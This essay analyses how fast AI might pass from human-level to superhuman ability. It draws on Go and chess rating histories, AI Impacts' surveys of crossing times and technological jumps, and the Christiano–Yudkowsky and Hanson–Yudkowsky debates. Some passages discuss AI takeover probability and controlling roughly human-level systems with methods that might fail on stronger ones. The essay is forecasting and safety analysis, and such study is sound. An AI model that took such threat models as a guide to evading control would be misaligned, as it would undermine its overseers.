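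Brundage did better by using DeepMind's published tests. He extrapolated the relationship between graphics processors and rating from the two seconds of thinking per move used in the tests to about five minutes. This alone brought AlphaGo's rating to around 3,500, close to his estimate of Lee's strength. He also expected the software to improve, so he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

### When surprise counts as evidence

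Surprise is evidence of a discontinuity when the people surprised had made a forecast from a trend, in a unit they chose beforehand, and the result fell far outside that forecast. Coulom knew the field as well as anyone, but Brundage describes Coulom's estimate as intuitive, so an error in it may reflect only the lack of a model. A forecast should also account for effort. Brundage thought it was unclear whether AlphaGo broke a trend adjusted for DeepMind's staff, data and hardware, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

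The superforecaster's mistake is more informative. He or she expected five months to be too short for AlphaGo to improve enough, which was a sensible extrapolation from chess and earlier Go programs. By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo gained 595 points in the five months between the two matches, which would have taken three years at the old rate. More hardware and time per move could explain some of that gain, as Brundage's projection shows.

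Even people who had just seen Lee lose underestimated how quickly AlphaGo would improve. After the match, Uberdude wondered whether AlphaGo would be giving top professionals a three-stone handicap "in a few years". Fourteen months later, DeepMind announced that Master was three stones stronger than the version that had beaten Lee.

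## How long programs took to pass through the human range

A program that improves smoothly can still pass through the human range quickly if that range is narrow. In chess the range is wide, with about 2,050 rating points between a beginner and Kasparov at his best. The top programs on the Swedish list gained 57 points a year, and at that rate crossing the range would take about 36 years. If the range were only 100 points, the same trend would cross it in under two years. Go programs took decades to get from beginner to champion, even though AlphaGo's jump was probably larger than any in the chess record.

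### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky has long argued that the human range of intelligence is tiny. His essay *My Childhood Role Model* has a diagram that places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of a long line. The village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts and perhaps some minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain has a different design. Yudkowsky thinks a chimpanzee could not tell the two people apart. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

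If Yudkowsky is right, AI could take decades to reach the level of an ordinary person and then pass Einstein almost at once. Alexander imagines an AI that reaches mouse level in 2020, chimpanzee level in 2030, an ordinary person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* points out that slow progress between the last two levels would give people time to see powerful AI coming.

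In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Grace argues that the similarity of human brains does not imply that AI will cross the human range quickly. Grace compares brains to a yard of rocket cars that look alike, although some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. If a slow car has a broken fuel tank, a mechanic can fix it in an afternoon, because the car already contains nearly all the design work for a fast one. Someone building a car from scratch who has just matched the slowest car is still far from matching the fastest.

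People may differ in intelligence for a similar reason. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some people's brains would work better than others' even if the brain's design were hard to improve. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living person's, yet AI surpassed the abilities of a dead person long ago and did not quickly reach those of a living one.

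This argument removes a reason to expect a fast crossing, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. Grace's evidence for a slow crossing comes from games. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), she reports that chess programs took about four decades to go from beginner to champion, and backgammon programs about two. She knew of fewer clear cases that took only years, and the most obvious were easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. If general ability is a combination of many skills that cross the human range at different times, it should rise gradually too.

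Grace also suggested why general AI might cross the human range faster. Doubling the hardware made a chess program only 30 to 60 Elo points stronger. In people, brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, and its standard deviation is about 10%. Doubling brain size is therefore an increase of about seven standard deviations, which would correspond to about two standard deviations of intelligence, or perhaps 300 Elo points. On those figures, gaining 2,000 points would take about seven doublings of brain size, compared with 33 to 67 doublings of a chess program's hardware. Grace calls the correlations behind this estimate problematic. The estimate also depends on a pattern among brains of fairly similar size holding for a brain twice as large.

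### Crossing times for five tasks

In 2020, AI Impacts published estimates of how long AI took to cross the human range in several tasks. Grace wrote the pages on board games, and her colleague Rick Korzekwa wrote the other two.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: Bernstein's program, rated about 800 | 2006: Rybka passes Kasparov's record rating | about 49 |
| Go | Before 1987: programs better than beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats Ke Jie | over 30 |
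| Draughts | About 1956: Arthur Samuel's program | 1994: Chinook draws six games with the world champion | about 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998: the game's release | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | about 21 |
| Image classification | 2012: AlexNet | 2015: ResNet | 3 |

The chess figure is longer than Grace's earlier "four decades" because it ends with desktop software instead of Deep Blue. The figure's start date is poorly sourced, but even counting from MacHack's club-level play in 1967, programs took 30 years to beat Kasparov.

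For Go, Grace reused the rough estimates from her 2013 survey and did not try to find the exact year in which programs reached beginner level. According to the British Go Association's history, Zobrist's 1968 program could just beat a beginner, which suggests a much earlier start than 1987. Counting from 1968, Go took 49 years, the same as chess. The end date of 2017 is more certain. AlphaGo's three wins against Ke Jie don't prove that it was stronger than him, but later that year AlphaGo Zero beat the same version of AlphaGo in 89 of 100 games. By the Elo formula, AlphaGo Zero would have been stronger than Ke even if the earlier version could beat him only 12% of the time.

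For draughts (checkers), the evidence for when programs entered and left the human range is weaker. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) takes 1956 as a likely start because Samuel showed his program on television that year. A demonstration to IBM's shareholders reportedly raised the share price by fifteen points, which AI Impacts treats as a weak sign that the program played at least as well as a beginner. In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as a former state champion, though he did not win the title until 1966.

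The checkers program Chinook never won a match against the champion, Marion Tinsley. In 1994, Tinsley withdrew from their match with pancreatic cancer after six draws, and Chinook took the title. Programs may therefore have passed the best human after 1994, but no later than 2007, when researchers worked out how to guarantee a draw from the starting position. Checkers programs thus took between 33 and 51 years to pass through the human range.

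The 21-year estimate for StarCraft is the least reliable of the four for games. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) starts the range at the game's release, based on private conversations with people who write programs to play StarCraft. Their impression was that someone could have written a program to beat a novice by then. The range ends with a match in a different game, StarCraft II (released in 2010), in which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a player called MaNa 5–0. MaNa seems to have ranked only about 13th on the professional circuit in the year of the match, and how AlphaStar compares with humans also depends on whether it may give commands faster than a person can. The estimate could be too long if StarCraft II counts as a new task, or too short if the range has to end at the best player under equal conditions.

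Image classification is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because AI Impacts compared programs with people who had little or no practice. The task was to name what a photograph shows, with five guesses allowed. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried it, and their median score was 81%. AlexNet scored about 85% in 2012. For the top of the range, AI Impacts used one trained annotator, who made errors on 5.1% of images. ResNet brought the error rate down to 4.5% in 2015. The annotator had practised on a few hundred images, while chess champions train for most of their lives. Hardly anyone sorts photographs competitively, so nobody knows how good a gifted person could become. The human range in chess would also look narrow if it ended at the level of a keen novice.

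Programs took over 14 years to match untrained people at recognising objects, whereas in chess they seem to have played at beginner level as soon as they could play a complete game. People are good at recognising objects without special training, so most of the hard work for programs came before they reached the human range.

These cases may not be typical. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* acknowledges that most of its best evidence comes from board games. Good data are hard to find elsewhere because, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes, researchers sometimes compare programs only with experts. That leaves no record of when those programs passed beginners.

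### Decades or five months in Go

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, uses Go to support a fast crossing. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. This is roughly accurate for whole matches, though AlphaGo lost a game to Lee Sedol. The crossing time depends on where the range starts:

| Level from which to count | When programs reached it | Time until AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016 |
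|---|---|---|
| Able to beat a beginner | 1968 | 48 years |
| Amateur 1 dan | 2009 | 7 years |
| Amateur 5 dan | Early 2012 | 4 years |
| Able to beat a professional without a handicap | October 2015 | 5 months |

The dan levels in the table are the ranks that Zen earned on the KGS server. They come from a blog post by Chris Ball, which *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* (Leitl, 2012) reproduces. According to the post, the computer scientist John Tromp, roughly a 1 dan player, offered in 1997 to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won $1,000 when he beat Many Faces of Go 4–0 in 2010, but he lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012. By then only about 100 active tournament players in the United States were clearly stronger than Zen.

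Short histories of computer Go tend to omit the roughly four years that programs spent near the level of the strongest amateurs. Alexander once summarised the record in three steps: in 1997, the best program needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old child; by September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game; and in March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Each step is accurate, but the summary omits those four years. The child was also presumably one of the trainee professionals who played in the Ing prize games, and would have beaten most adult players easily.

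People argued about the omission in 2025 when discussing MIRI's essay, which said that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. One critic replied that this was false for chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing and programming, and that it fit Go only if the task was defined as beating one of the top thousand professionals.

A defender of the essay accepted that the wording was exaggerated. He estimated that programs took about eight years to cross the human range in Go and forty in chess. But he argued that if a task is narrow enough, AI can go suddenly from useless to better than people at it. If someone needs photographs labelled with less than 10% error, AlexNet is useless to them, but a few years later ResNet does the job faster and more cheaply than any person. He suggested that Go engines likewise went "instantly" from being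 too weak to serve as training opponents to being far better ones than any human.

Another commenter, who knew people who had trained against Zen, disagreed. Zen was stronger than the vast majority of hobbyists by 2011 or 2012, and he thought that by 2014 it was useful even to people preparing to qualify as professionals. He also doubted that AlphaGo could have beaten Lee in October 2015, and Lee still won a game the following March. He thought that even today the advantage of training with an engine is not vast, because it depends mostly on how the student uses the engine.

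Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professional Go players now train with programs like KataGo every day, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the same move as the AI over 37% of the time.

The flip was therefore "instant" only for players near the top. Programs had been useful opponents for club players for years before AlphaGo, but not for the best professionals. The choice of starting point also affects forecasts for general AI. A range that starts with people who have never played includes everything a person gains from years of study. A narrower range would compare how good different people could become if they all trained hard. One participant in the takeoff debate guessed that an average person could reach a few amateur dan with hard training, which would leave about ten stones between an unusually weak trained player and the best.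 At one stone a year, programs would cross that range in about a decade.

The trained range is the relevant one for whether AI can replace workers, because employers compare AI with people who already know their jobs. The full range matters more for advance warning, since even a beginner-level program is a sign that a stronger one may follow.

MIRI's essay also cites AlphaGo Zero, which went from random play to superhuman strength in three days. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* doesn't count the length of such training runs as crossing times, because programs had first reached a weak player's level decades earlier. It concedes that the runs may still be relevant to how fast a future system could cross the range. The three days don't include the decades researchers had already spent finding the method and building the hardware.

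### Why the human range might be so wide

Alexander found first Yudkowsky's argument and then Grace's evidence convincing, and tried to reconcile them in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. The mutations Grace cites explain why people differ, but he thinks they don't solve the puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person still seems far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

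Alexander's next explanation is that brains did not evolve for chess. He compares a chess player to a child whose powerful computer has been locked by her parents to run only Minecraft. She can build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it will manage only a few operations a second. Bad players may be using their brains in a similarly indirect way, while masters use much more of the brain's power. This would explain why programs can match weak human players so easily. It also fits the speed with which programs crossed the human range in image classification, a task that brains did evolve for. Alexander sees driving as a counterexample, because it too depends on recognising objects and moving among them, yet self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

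Perhaps programs are never at a human level in any simple sense. A self-driving car may have superhuman reflexes but drive very badly on ice, so its average performance falls within the human range. In chess, people could still find weaknesses in computers long after Deep Blue's victory, and a human and a computer together could beat either alone. But Alexander finds it surprising that such different strengths and weaknesses would so often average out to within the human range.

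He ends up favouring the idea that the human range is enormous. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some scale of intelligence, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an ordinary person 100 and Einstein 200. The human range, from 50 to 200, then covers three-quarters of the distance from zero to Einstein. An AI that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score would need another 45 to reach Einstein's at the same rate.

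He invented those scores, and real measurements don't settle the matter. One measure of brain size relative to body size gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Felten had the same difficulty with chess ratings.

In Go, the human range takes up most of the scale explored so far. Nearly 40 ranks separate a 30 kyu beginner from the best professionals. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo received a two-stone handicap against KataGo and won 2–1, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Most people in the Go world had expected him to win one game at most. He had five hours to think in the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, so an engine with more time might be worth another stone or so. Ten years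 after AlphaGo, the best programs still seem to be only a few stones above the best human. However, even a perfect Go player can give only so many stones, and nobody knows of a similar limit on intelligence in general.

Alexander finds a wide human range only partly reassuring. AI improving steadily would take a long time to cross it, as it did in chess. But evolution went from apes to humans quickly, which suggests that intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger afterward.

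One of his readers proposed a more ordinary explanation, that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance. Nobody stages a contest in compiling spreadsheets, where computers won at once, or in political charm, where they had no hope in 2017. On this account, long crossing times would be common in the record because short ones attract no audience. This objection is hard to answer from games alone, because games become famous tests of AI when programs spend years approaching the champion.

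### How long AI stays useful but beatable

For takeoff, the important part of the crossing is the time between AI good enough to change the economy and AI strong enough to be dangerous. Some participants in the 2025 exchange thought that even a few years of roughly human-level AI would change the outlook considerably, because everyone could see that something important was happening, and researchers could use such systems for safety research and control them with methods that might fail on much stronger ones. One critic judged that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. The essay's defenders doubted that it would help so much, and one argued that experience with a baby dragon does not show whether a city can survive its first adult dragon.

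Chess players at every level had a long time to play programs near their own strength. Kasparov's defeat came 19 years after a program's first serious win over a master and nine years after Deep Thought beat a grandmaster. In Go, amateurs had four to seven years with programs of roughly their own strength. Professionals had five months, and they could not practise against AlphaGo because DeepMind had not released it.

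## Whether jumps occur mainly where little effort has been spent

Christiano thinks AlphaGo jumped ahead because hardly anyone had worked on Go programs before DeepMind did. He expects smoother progress toward AGI, because such a valuable technology attracts a great deal of work long before anyone finishes it.

### The argument from neglect

Christiano made this case in pieces during several online conversations in 2021. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

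1. Before DeepMind, very few people worked on Go programs.
2. A field that few people have worked on still has large, easy improvements left to find.
3. When a big, well-funded team enters such a field, it finds many of them quickly, and performance jumps.
4. If a technology is worth a lot of money, many people are already working on it, so nobody can enter late and do this.
5. AGI would be worth an enormous amount, so progress toward it should be smoother than progress in Go.

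The claim that little effort had gone into Go before AlphaGo is well supported. One programmer wrote most of Zen, and Facebook had one or two people working on darkforest. Brundage put the AlphaGo team at 15 to 20, significantly more than any earlier Go project he knew of. In a September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky about takeoff, Christiano said that you "pull an AlphaGo" when the record passes from an individual programmer to a large lab, and that even then the jump amounts to only a few years of progress.

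Chess fits this pattern less well. Deep Blue, perhaps eight years ahead of desktop programs, also came from a large company competing with small teams. But two people produced Rybka 3's four-year jump, after programmers had worked on computer chess for half a century.

Christiano accepts that an individual AI project can go from failure to success when someone learns a missing trick. He doesn't expect this to happen to the best system in a busy field, because its developers have already found the easy improvements.

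He also said that predicting AlphaGo Zero's strength would require knowing how progress depends on research spending, though he thought most reasonable assumptions would be roughly right. But those assumptions give a wide range of predictions. Suppose a team ten times the usual size works for two years. If progress is proportional to the number of people, the team makes 20 years of progress at the old rate and finishes 18 years ahead of the old trend. If progress grows with the square root of the number of people, it makes 6.3 years of progress and finishes about four years ahead. Most estimates of AlphaGo Zero's lead fall between these figures, so effort can explain the jump, but it could have explained a much smaller or larger one equally well.

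In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected spending to reach trillions by the time AI was transforming the economy, but thought that hundreds of billions would already make it hard for one group to pull ahead. He said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if, for example, spending leapt from a total of $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

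### Inventions and industries

Yudkowsky doubts that a valuable technology has to improve smoothly. In his later discussion with Christiano and colleagues, he asked whether AGI will be more like an innovation or like a measure of a whole industry's performance. Many small improvements add up to steady growth in an industry, but an innovation can go from not working to working.

His examples are the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the atomic bomb. The Wrights built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not planes that flew 80% slower. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 more on average, and grows if each produces 1.001. Someone looking back can always find a nearly identical earlier system, but it may have existed only an hour earlier and had almost no effect.

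Christiano agreed that the distinction between inventions and industries captures much of their disagreement. He argued that inventions usually start small and become industries as they grow. The Wright Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and he thinks this is closely related to why so few people were working on flight.

The atomic bomb was a harder case for him, and he called it the outer limit of what looked plausible for AI. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars. The bomb would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more to give significantly more destruction or deterrence per dollar. He also thought it no coincidence that the United States, with about 35% of the world's munitions spending, built the bomb. But he added that the Manhattan Project was only a couple of percent of munitions spending. This weakens his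 case, because a small part of a very well-funded field produced that field's most famous jump.

Before Christiano made these points about cost, Yudkowsky said there will always be some graph on which nuclear weapons look like business as usual, especially a graph of destruction per dollar across the whole industry.

He also doubts that investors reliably find valuable things early. Financial markets have far more participants than AI research and are easier to enter, yet in his view they reacted late to Covid and to the mortgage crisis. His example within AI was machine translation. He guessed that 300 programmers might be working on it worldwide, but that most were applying existing techniques to new languages or making tiny changes that beat the record by 1.2%, which left very few trying new ideas. Christiano did not expect an outsider to beat Google at cheap translation between major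 languages, but he found it quite plausible that ten competent people could significantly outperform Google Translate. He said he would need to know the economics before deciding how surprising that would be.

### How often technologies jump

History gives some idea of how common such jumps are. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. They found jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress in 20 of the trends, and jumps worth at least a hundred years in 15. Many of these were departures from sparse or noisy trends. Only ten events caused a jump of at least a hundred years that clearly broke with an established trend:

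| Event, in order of date | What jumped | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
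| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

These events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%, which is too high an estimate for technology in general because AI Impacts (2019) looked where jumps seemed likely. It started from about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt, many of them from the public. Another researcher did a quicker survey of 50 technologies and put 12 in the "big" category. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 8%. AI Impacts also studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which is a smaller bias in the other direction.

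The survey gives Christiano some indirect support. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that jumps were far more common in side features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures. The 16 trends in side features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had a jump of a hundred years. People presumably put more effort into a product's main job than into its side features. But Grace's team did not measure whether effort makes a trend smoother, and she lists it as an open question.

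Some of the ten events fit the argument from neglect well. As far as Grace can tell, the Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought that would be good. Its owners never filled the cargo holds. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and useful mainly for frightening Parisians. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

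Nuclear weapons fit this pattern poorly. Over roughly a thousand years, earlier explosives had gone from about half to twice the power of TNT per unit of weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace says the project's cost, $23 billion in 2018 dollars, was presumably a sharp increase in spending on explosives research, so the bomb may belong with Christiano's exception for sudden surges. She also suggests that scientists understood such a weapon was possible only when it was already well worth building on a huge scale. This explanation is harder to reconcile with Christiano's view, because such a late discovery leaves no time for a small industry to grow first. Yudkowsky was also right that the choice of graph matters, because AI Impacts found no clear jump in destruction per dollar, though its evidence on cost is weak.

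Aviation partly supports each side. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles per hour, which ocean liners averaged by 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. It could not fly nearly that far, and when a plane first could, in 1919, planes were about four times as fast as the best liner. The airspeed record contains only one jump of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976. So an invention that started small and improved fairly steadily, as Christiano would expect, still caused a sudden change in the speed of Atlantic crossings when its range passed a threshold. People who followed aviation could have predicted this change, but not from crossing speeds alone.

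Progress also often sped up after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. AlphaGo fits the pattern, because it gained more rating points after the Fan Hui match than the version in that match had over Crazy Stone.

The survey included only two trends in AI, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither had a ten-year jump. AI Impacts has said it would consider jumps near AGI more likely if recent AI had produced a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been working to improve. Go is a borderline case in both size and prior effort, since the lead was about ten years and the teams in the field were very small.

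### Where one field ends and another begins

One reader of the debate objected that Christiano's prediction depends on how he draws the boundary of a "field". When the Wright brothers started, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. A successful startup may be alone in its niche but part of the crowded software industry. Defenders of the theory could therefore fit it to any outcome. If a small group created AGI with some new "Technology X", they could say afterwards that few people had been working on Technology X, even though many were working on AI.

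Christiano answered using the broadest boundary, saying he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing one at any task people care a lot about, even one as general as making money. He agreed that this happens sometimes, but said it accounts for a minority of progress. He added that the Technology X argument applies equally to semiconductors, rockets and solar panels, so if it were right, abrupt progress should be common in those fields too. He said new approaches usually start out worse than the old ones. In important areas, people notice and invest well before the new approach catches up, so both improve smoothly and anyone can estimate when the new one will overtake the old. His examples were solar power, digital computers and early cars. When something seems to come from nowhere, he thinks the usual reason is that a large private project did, say, 20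 person-years of work before announcing anything.

Go before AlphaGo looked somewhat like this. The first programs with deep neural networks were weaker than the best conventional programs but were improving faster. Someone following both kinds might have predicted that the neural network programs would soon lead, but not that DeepMind's program would lead by so much.

In a later reply, the objector suggested that the theory reverses cause and effect. A field with many small, profitable improvements attracts many people because ordinary researchers can make progress in it, while a field with only a few very large improvements left supports few. If so, a crowd of AI researchers shows that steady progress is possible now, but is little evidence that no large discovery remains. This is a strong objection, because historical correlations between crowding and smoothness can't show which caused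 the other. Christiano did allow a 10–20% chance of the kind of world Yudkowsky imagines.

### EfficientZero

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about a new result that seemed to test the theory within AI. It came from Atari 100k, a benchmark described in *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (2023). A program may take only 100,000 actions in each of 26 video games, about two hours of play. The usual allowance is 500 times larger.

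Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, presented a program called EfficientZero, based on DeepMind's MuZero. MuZero learns a model of how a game works and then uses tree search within that model. Ye and colleagues made three main changes:

- They trained the model to predict a full description of the next state of the game and compared it with what the screen showed next. This gives hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step, whereas MuZero learns from just a few, such as the score.
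- They had the program predict the total reward over the next several steps instead of the reward at each one. In the tennis-like game Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say on exactly which frame.
- They used the model to correct old training data, which came from earlier and weaker versions of the program.

EfficientZero's median score across the games was 109% of human performance, and its mean was 194%. No program had beaten the human level with so little play. DQN, an earlier program from DeepMind, had a median of 96% with 500 times as much data.

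Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view. DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero, yet a small academic team had apparently leapt past it, and Yudkowsky considered this kind of system the most relevant to AGI. He wanted to measure the jump by how much more play the previous best program would need to reach the same score. The writer Gwern guessed that the most efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as much.

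Christiano replied that MuZero had not been designed for such small amounts of data and had never held the record on this benchmark. The record belonged to SPR, a program from a smaller academic group. SPR already predicted future states in detail but did not use tree search, so adding it was an obvious improvement for anyone willing to do the difficult programming. He guessed that efficiency had risen fourfold one year and twofold the next, so another fourfold gain was fast but not astonishing.

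The scores support him if we measure progress in ratios. The first program designed for this benchmark had a median score of 14%. The best score before EfficientZero was about 41%, or 2.9 times as high, and EfficientZero's was 2.6 times as high as that. In percentage points, however, the second gain was 2.5 times as large as the first. Two earlier results are also very little evidence for a trend.

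Much depended on how hard DeepMind had tried to learn from little data, which nobody in the conversation knew. Christiano said that if DeepMind had put a similar effort into this and failed, he would have given a new team only a 10–20% chance of making big progress. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, thought the improved prediction was so obvious that she wondered why DeepMind had not tried it. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, speculated that it might harm performance in board games and that DeepMind wanted one method for everything. Richard Ngo, another participant, argued more generally that if DeepMind believed learning quickly from little data was on the path to AGI and still neglected it, then people who aim at AGI do not necessarily concentrate on the areas that matter. Christiano thought it quite possible that DeepMind found the benchmark uninteresting.

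Yudkowsky then asked whether the theory depends on AGI coming from mainstream research rather than "a weird corner". Christiano agreed that it does. He expected anything close to transformative AI to have more work behind it than language models had in 2021, and at least a thousand times more than EfficientZero's corner of the field had.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did not agree. Yudkowsky complained that if EfficientZero doesn't count because the area was unprofitable, then most of the smooth graphs that seem to favour Christiano shouldn't count either. Christiano said he would rather make predictions in advance than argue about past cases, and offered to bet on almost any question in machine learning. Yudkowsky found it hard to name a future event about which Christiano's theory implied a confident prediction, and they moved on to forecasts for 2024 about translation and self-driving cars.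 EfficientZero is weak evidence for either view, but the argument about it shows how easily someone can call a field neglected after progress in it has jumped.

### What the argument predicts for AI in 2026

In 2021 Christiano thought even language modelling was not very competitive, because it was still thousands of times smaller than the semiconductor industry. By late 2026 AI is among the most heavily funded fields, so his argument now supports firmer predictions. No laboratory should gain a lead like AlphaGo's in abilities that many companies are competing to sell. Each leading system should have slightly worse predecessors that were already valuable. Jumps should still occur in small areas when a large laboratory first takes an interest in them, as DeepMind did with Go.

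The heavy funding arrived quickly, which makes these predictions less secure in one way. Christiano made an exception for surges in spending. A company that buys far more computing power than its rivals can get ahead of the trend even in a crowded field. Secrecy could also make steady progress inside a company look like a jump to everyone else.

Yudkowsky's objection also still applies as funding grows. Companies can spend enormous sums on one approach while only a few people explore the alternatives, so a well-funded field may still have neglected areas. Christiano has said that a major AI application would count against his view if it came from a clever idea in an area where few people were working. How much it would count depends on how big the application is and how crowded the area is. He said that even one example a few factors of ten smaller in scale than transformative AI would seriously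 challenge his view.

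## Whether evidence from games carries over to general AI

Christiano thinks AGI will differ from Go because far more people will have worked on it. The economist Robin Hanson contrasted Go, which is one task, with AGI, which would have to do most of the mental work of an economy. Yudkowsky nevertheless thinks AlphaGo is evidence against Hanson's position.

### Yudkowsky's case from AlphaGo

Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about foom for years, first on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and then on stage in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local gain in AI's abilities. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition of "fast" as weeks or hours. By "local" he meant that one system would get far ahead of everything else. Hanson expected ability to come mainly from accumulated knowledge and from specialised components that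 companies would build and sell to each other. On this view, a laboratory could not get far ahead of everyone else because it would need their components.

Yudkowsky saw the match against Lee Sedol as a test of these views. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), he pointed out that DeepMind had not, as far as he knew, worked with any of the companies that sold Go programs. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which everyone in the field knew, but mostly worked out the details from scratch. Yudkowsky had observed in 2008 that AI companies did not trade components, and Hanson had answered that AI was still terrible and that companies would start trading as it improved. AI had improved by 2016, but Yudkowsky saw no sign of this trade.

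He also thought AlphaGo illustrated how fast a more general system might improve. A company would get an exciting result, put a lot of research and computing power into it, and have something much more powerful five months later. "We're not even in the recursive regime yet," he added, meaning that AI was not yet improving AI.

Yudkowsky had suggested in the essay that Lee was far outclassed, and that AlphaGo's apparent mistakes were moves too good for people to understand. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game of the match, he added a note conceding that machines might spend longer than he had thought being superhuman overall but flawed enough for people to beat. The successful attacks on KataGo in 2022 suggest that this period can last for years.

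AlphaGo Zero gave him a better case, which he made in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). Put together with the earlier essay, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One laboratory pulled far ahead of everyone else, and Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to far beyond any human in two years.
2. It did this with a simple, general method, without centuries of human Go knowledge or components from other companies.
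3. General AI will resemble Go in these respects.
4. AI that improves AI would make the gains faster still.
5. One laboratory could therefore gain an overwhelming lead in general ability within a short time.

The final AlphaGo was indeed ahead of the old trend, by seven to fourteen years according to most estimates. Two years is also about right, though that figure excludes the decades programs took to get from beginner to strong amateur.

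AlphaGo Zero did not use what people knew about how to play Go well, but it relied on what they knew about AI, including tree search and a type of network that other researchers had developed for recognising images. It also relied on Google's specialised chips. It replaced human knowledge of Go with practice, playing 4.9 million games in its first three days. A professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish fewer than 200,000.

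Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM." He admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepted that AI could make the economy grow much faster, but he doubted that one small system could overtake the rest of the world combined across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. In 2017 he wrote that progress averaged over all those tasks had been slow, and that at past rates AGI might take centuries. That estimate now looks too long, but his argument about breadth does not depend on it.

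Hanson compares firms with nations. A small team working in secret can greatly improve one firm's product. A nation makes so many products that a single innovation rarely changes its total output much, so nations grow more steadily than firms. He thinks AGI would need a range of abilities more like a nation's. A Go program has about the range of an ordinary software product, and such products sometimes improve in jumps.

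Suppose that general ability is the average of a hundred equally important skills. A ten-year jump in one skill puts the average only a tenth of a year ahead of its trend. A new method would have to cause a ten-year jump in all hundred to put the average ten years ahead.

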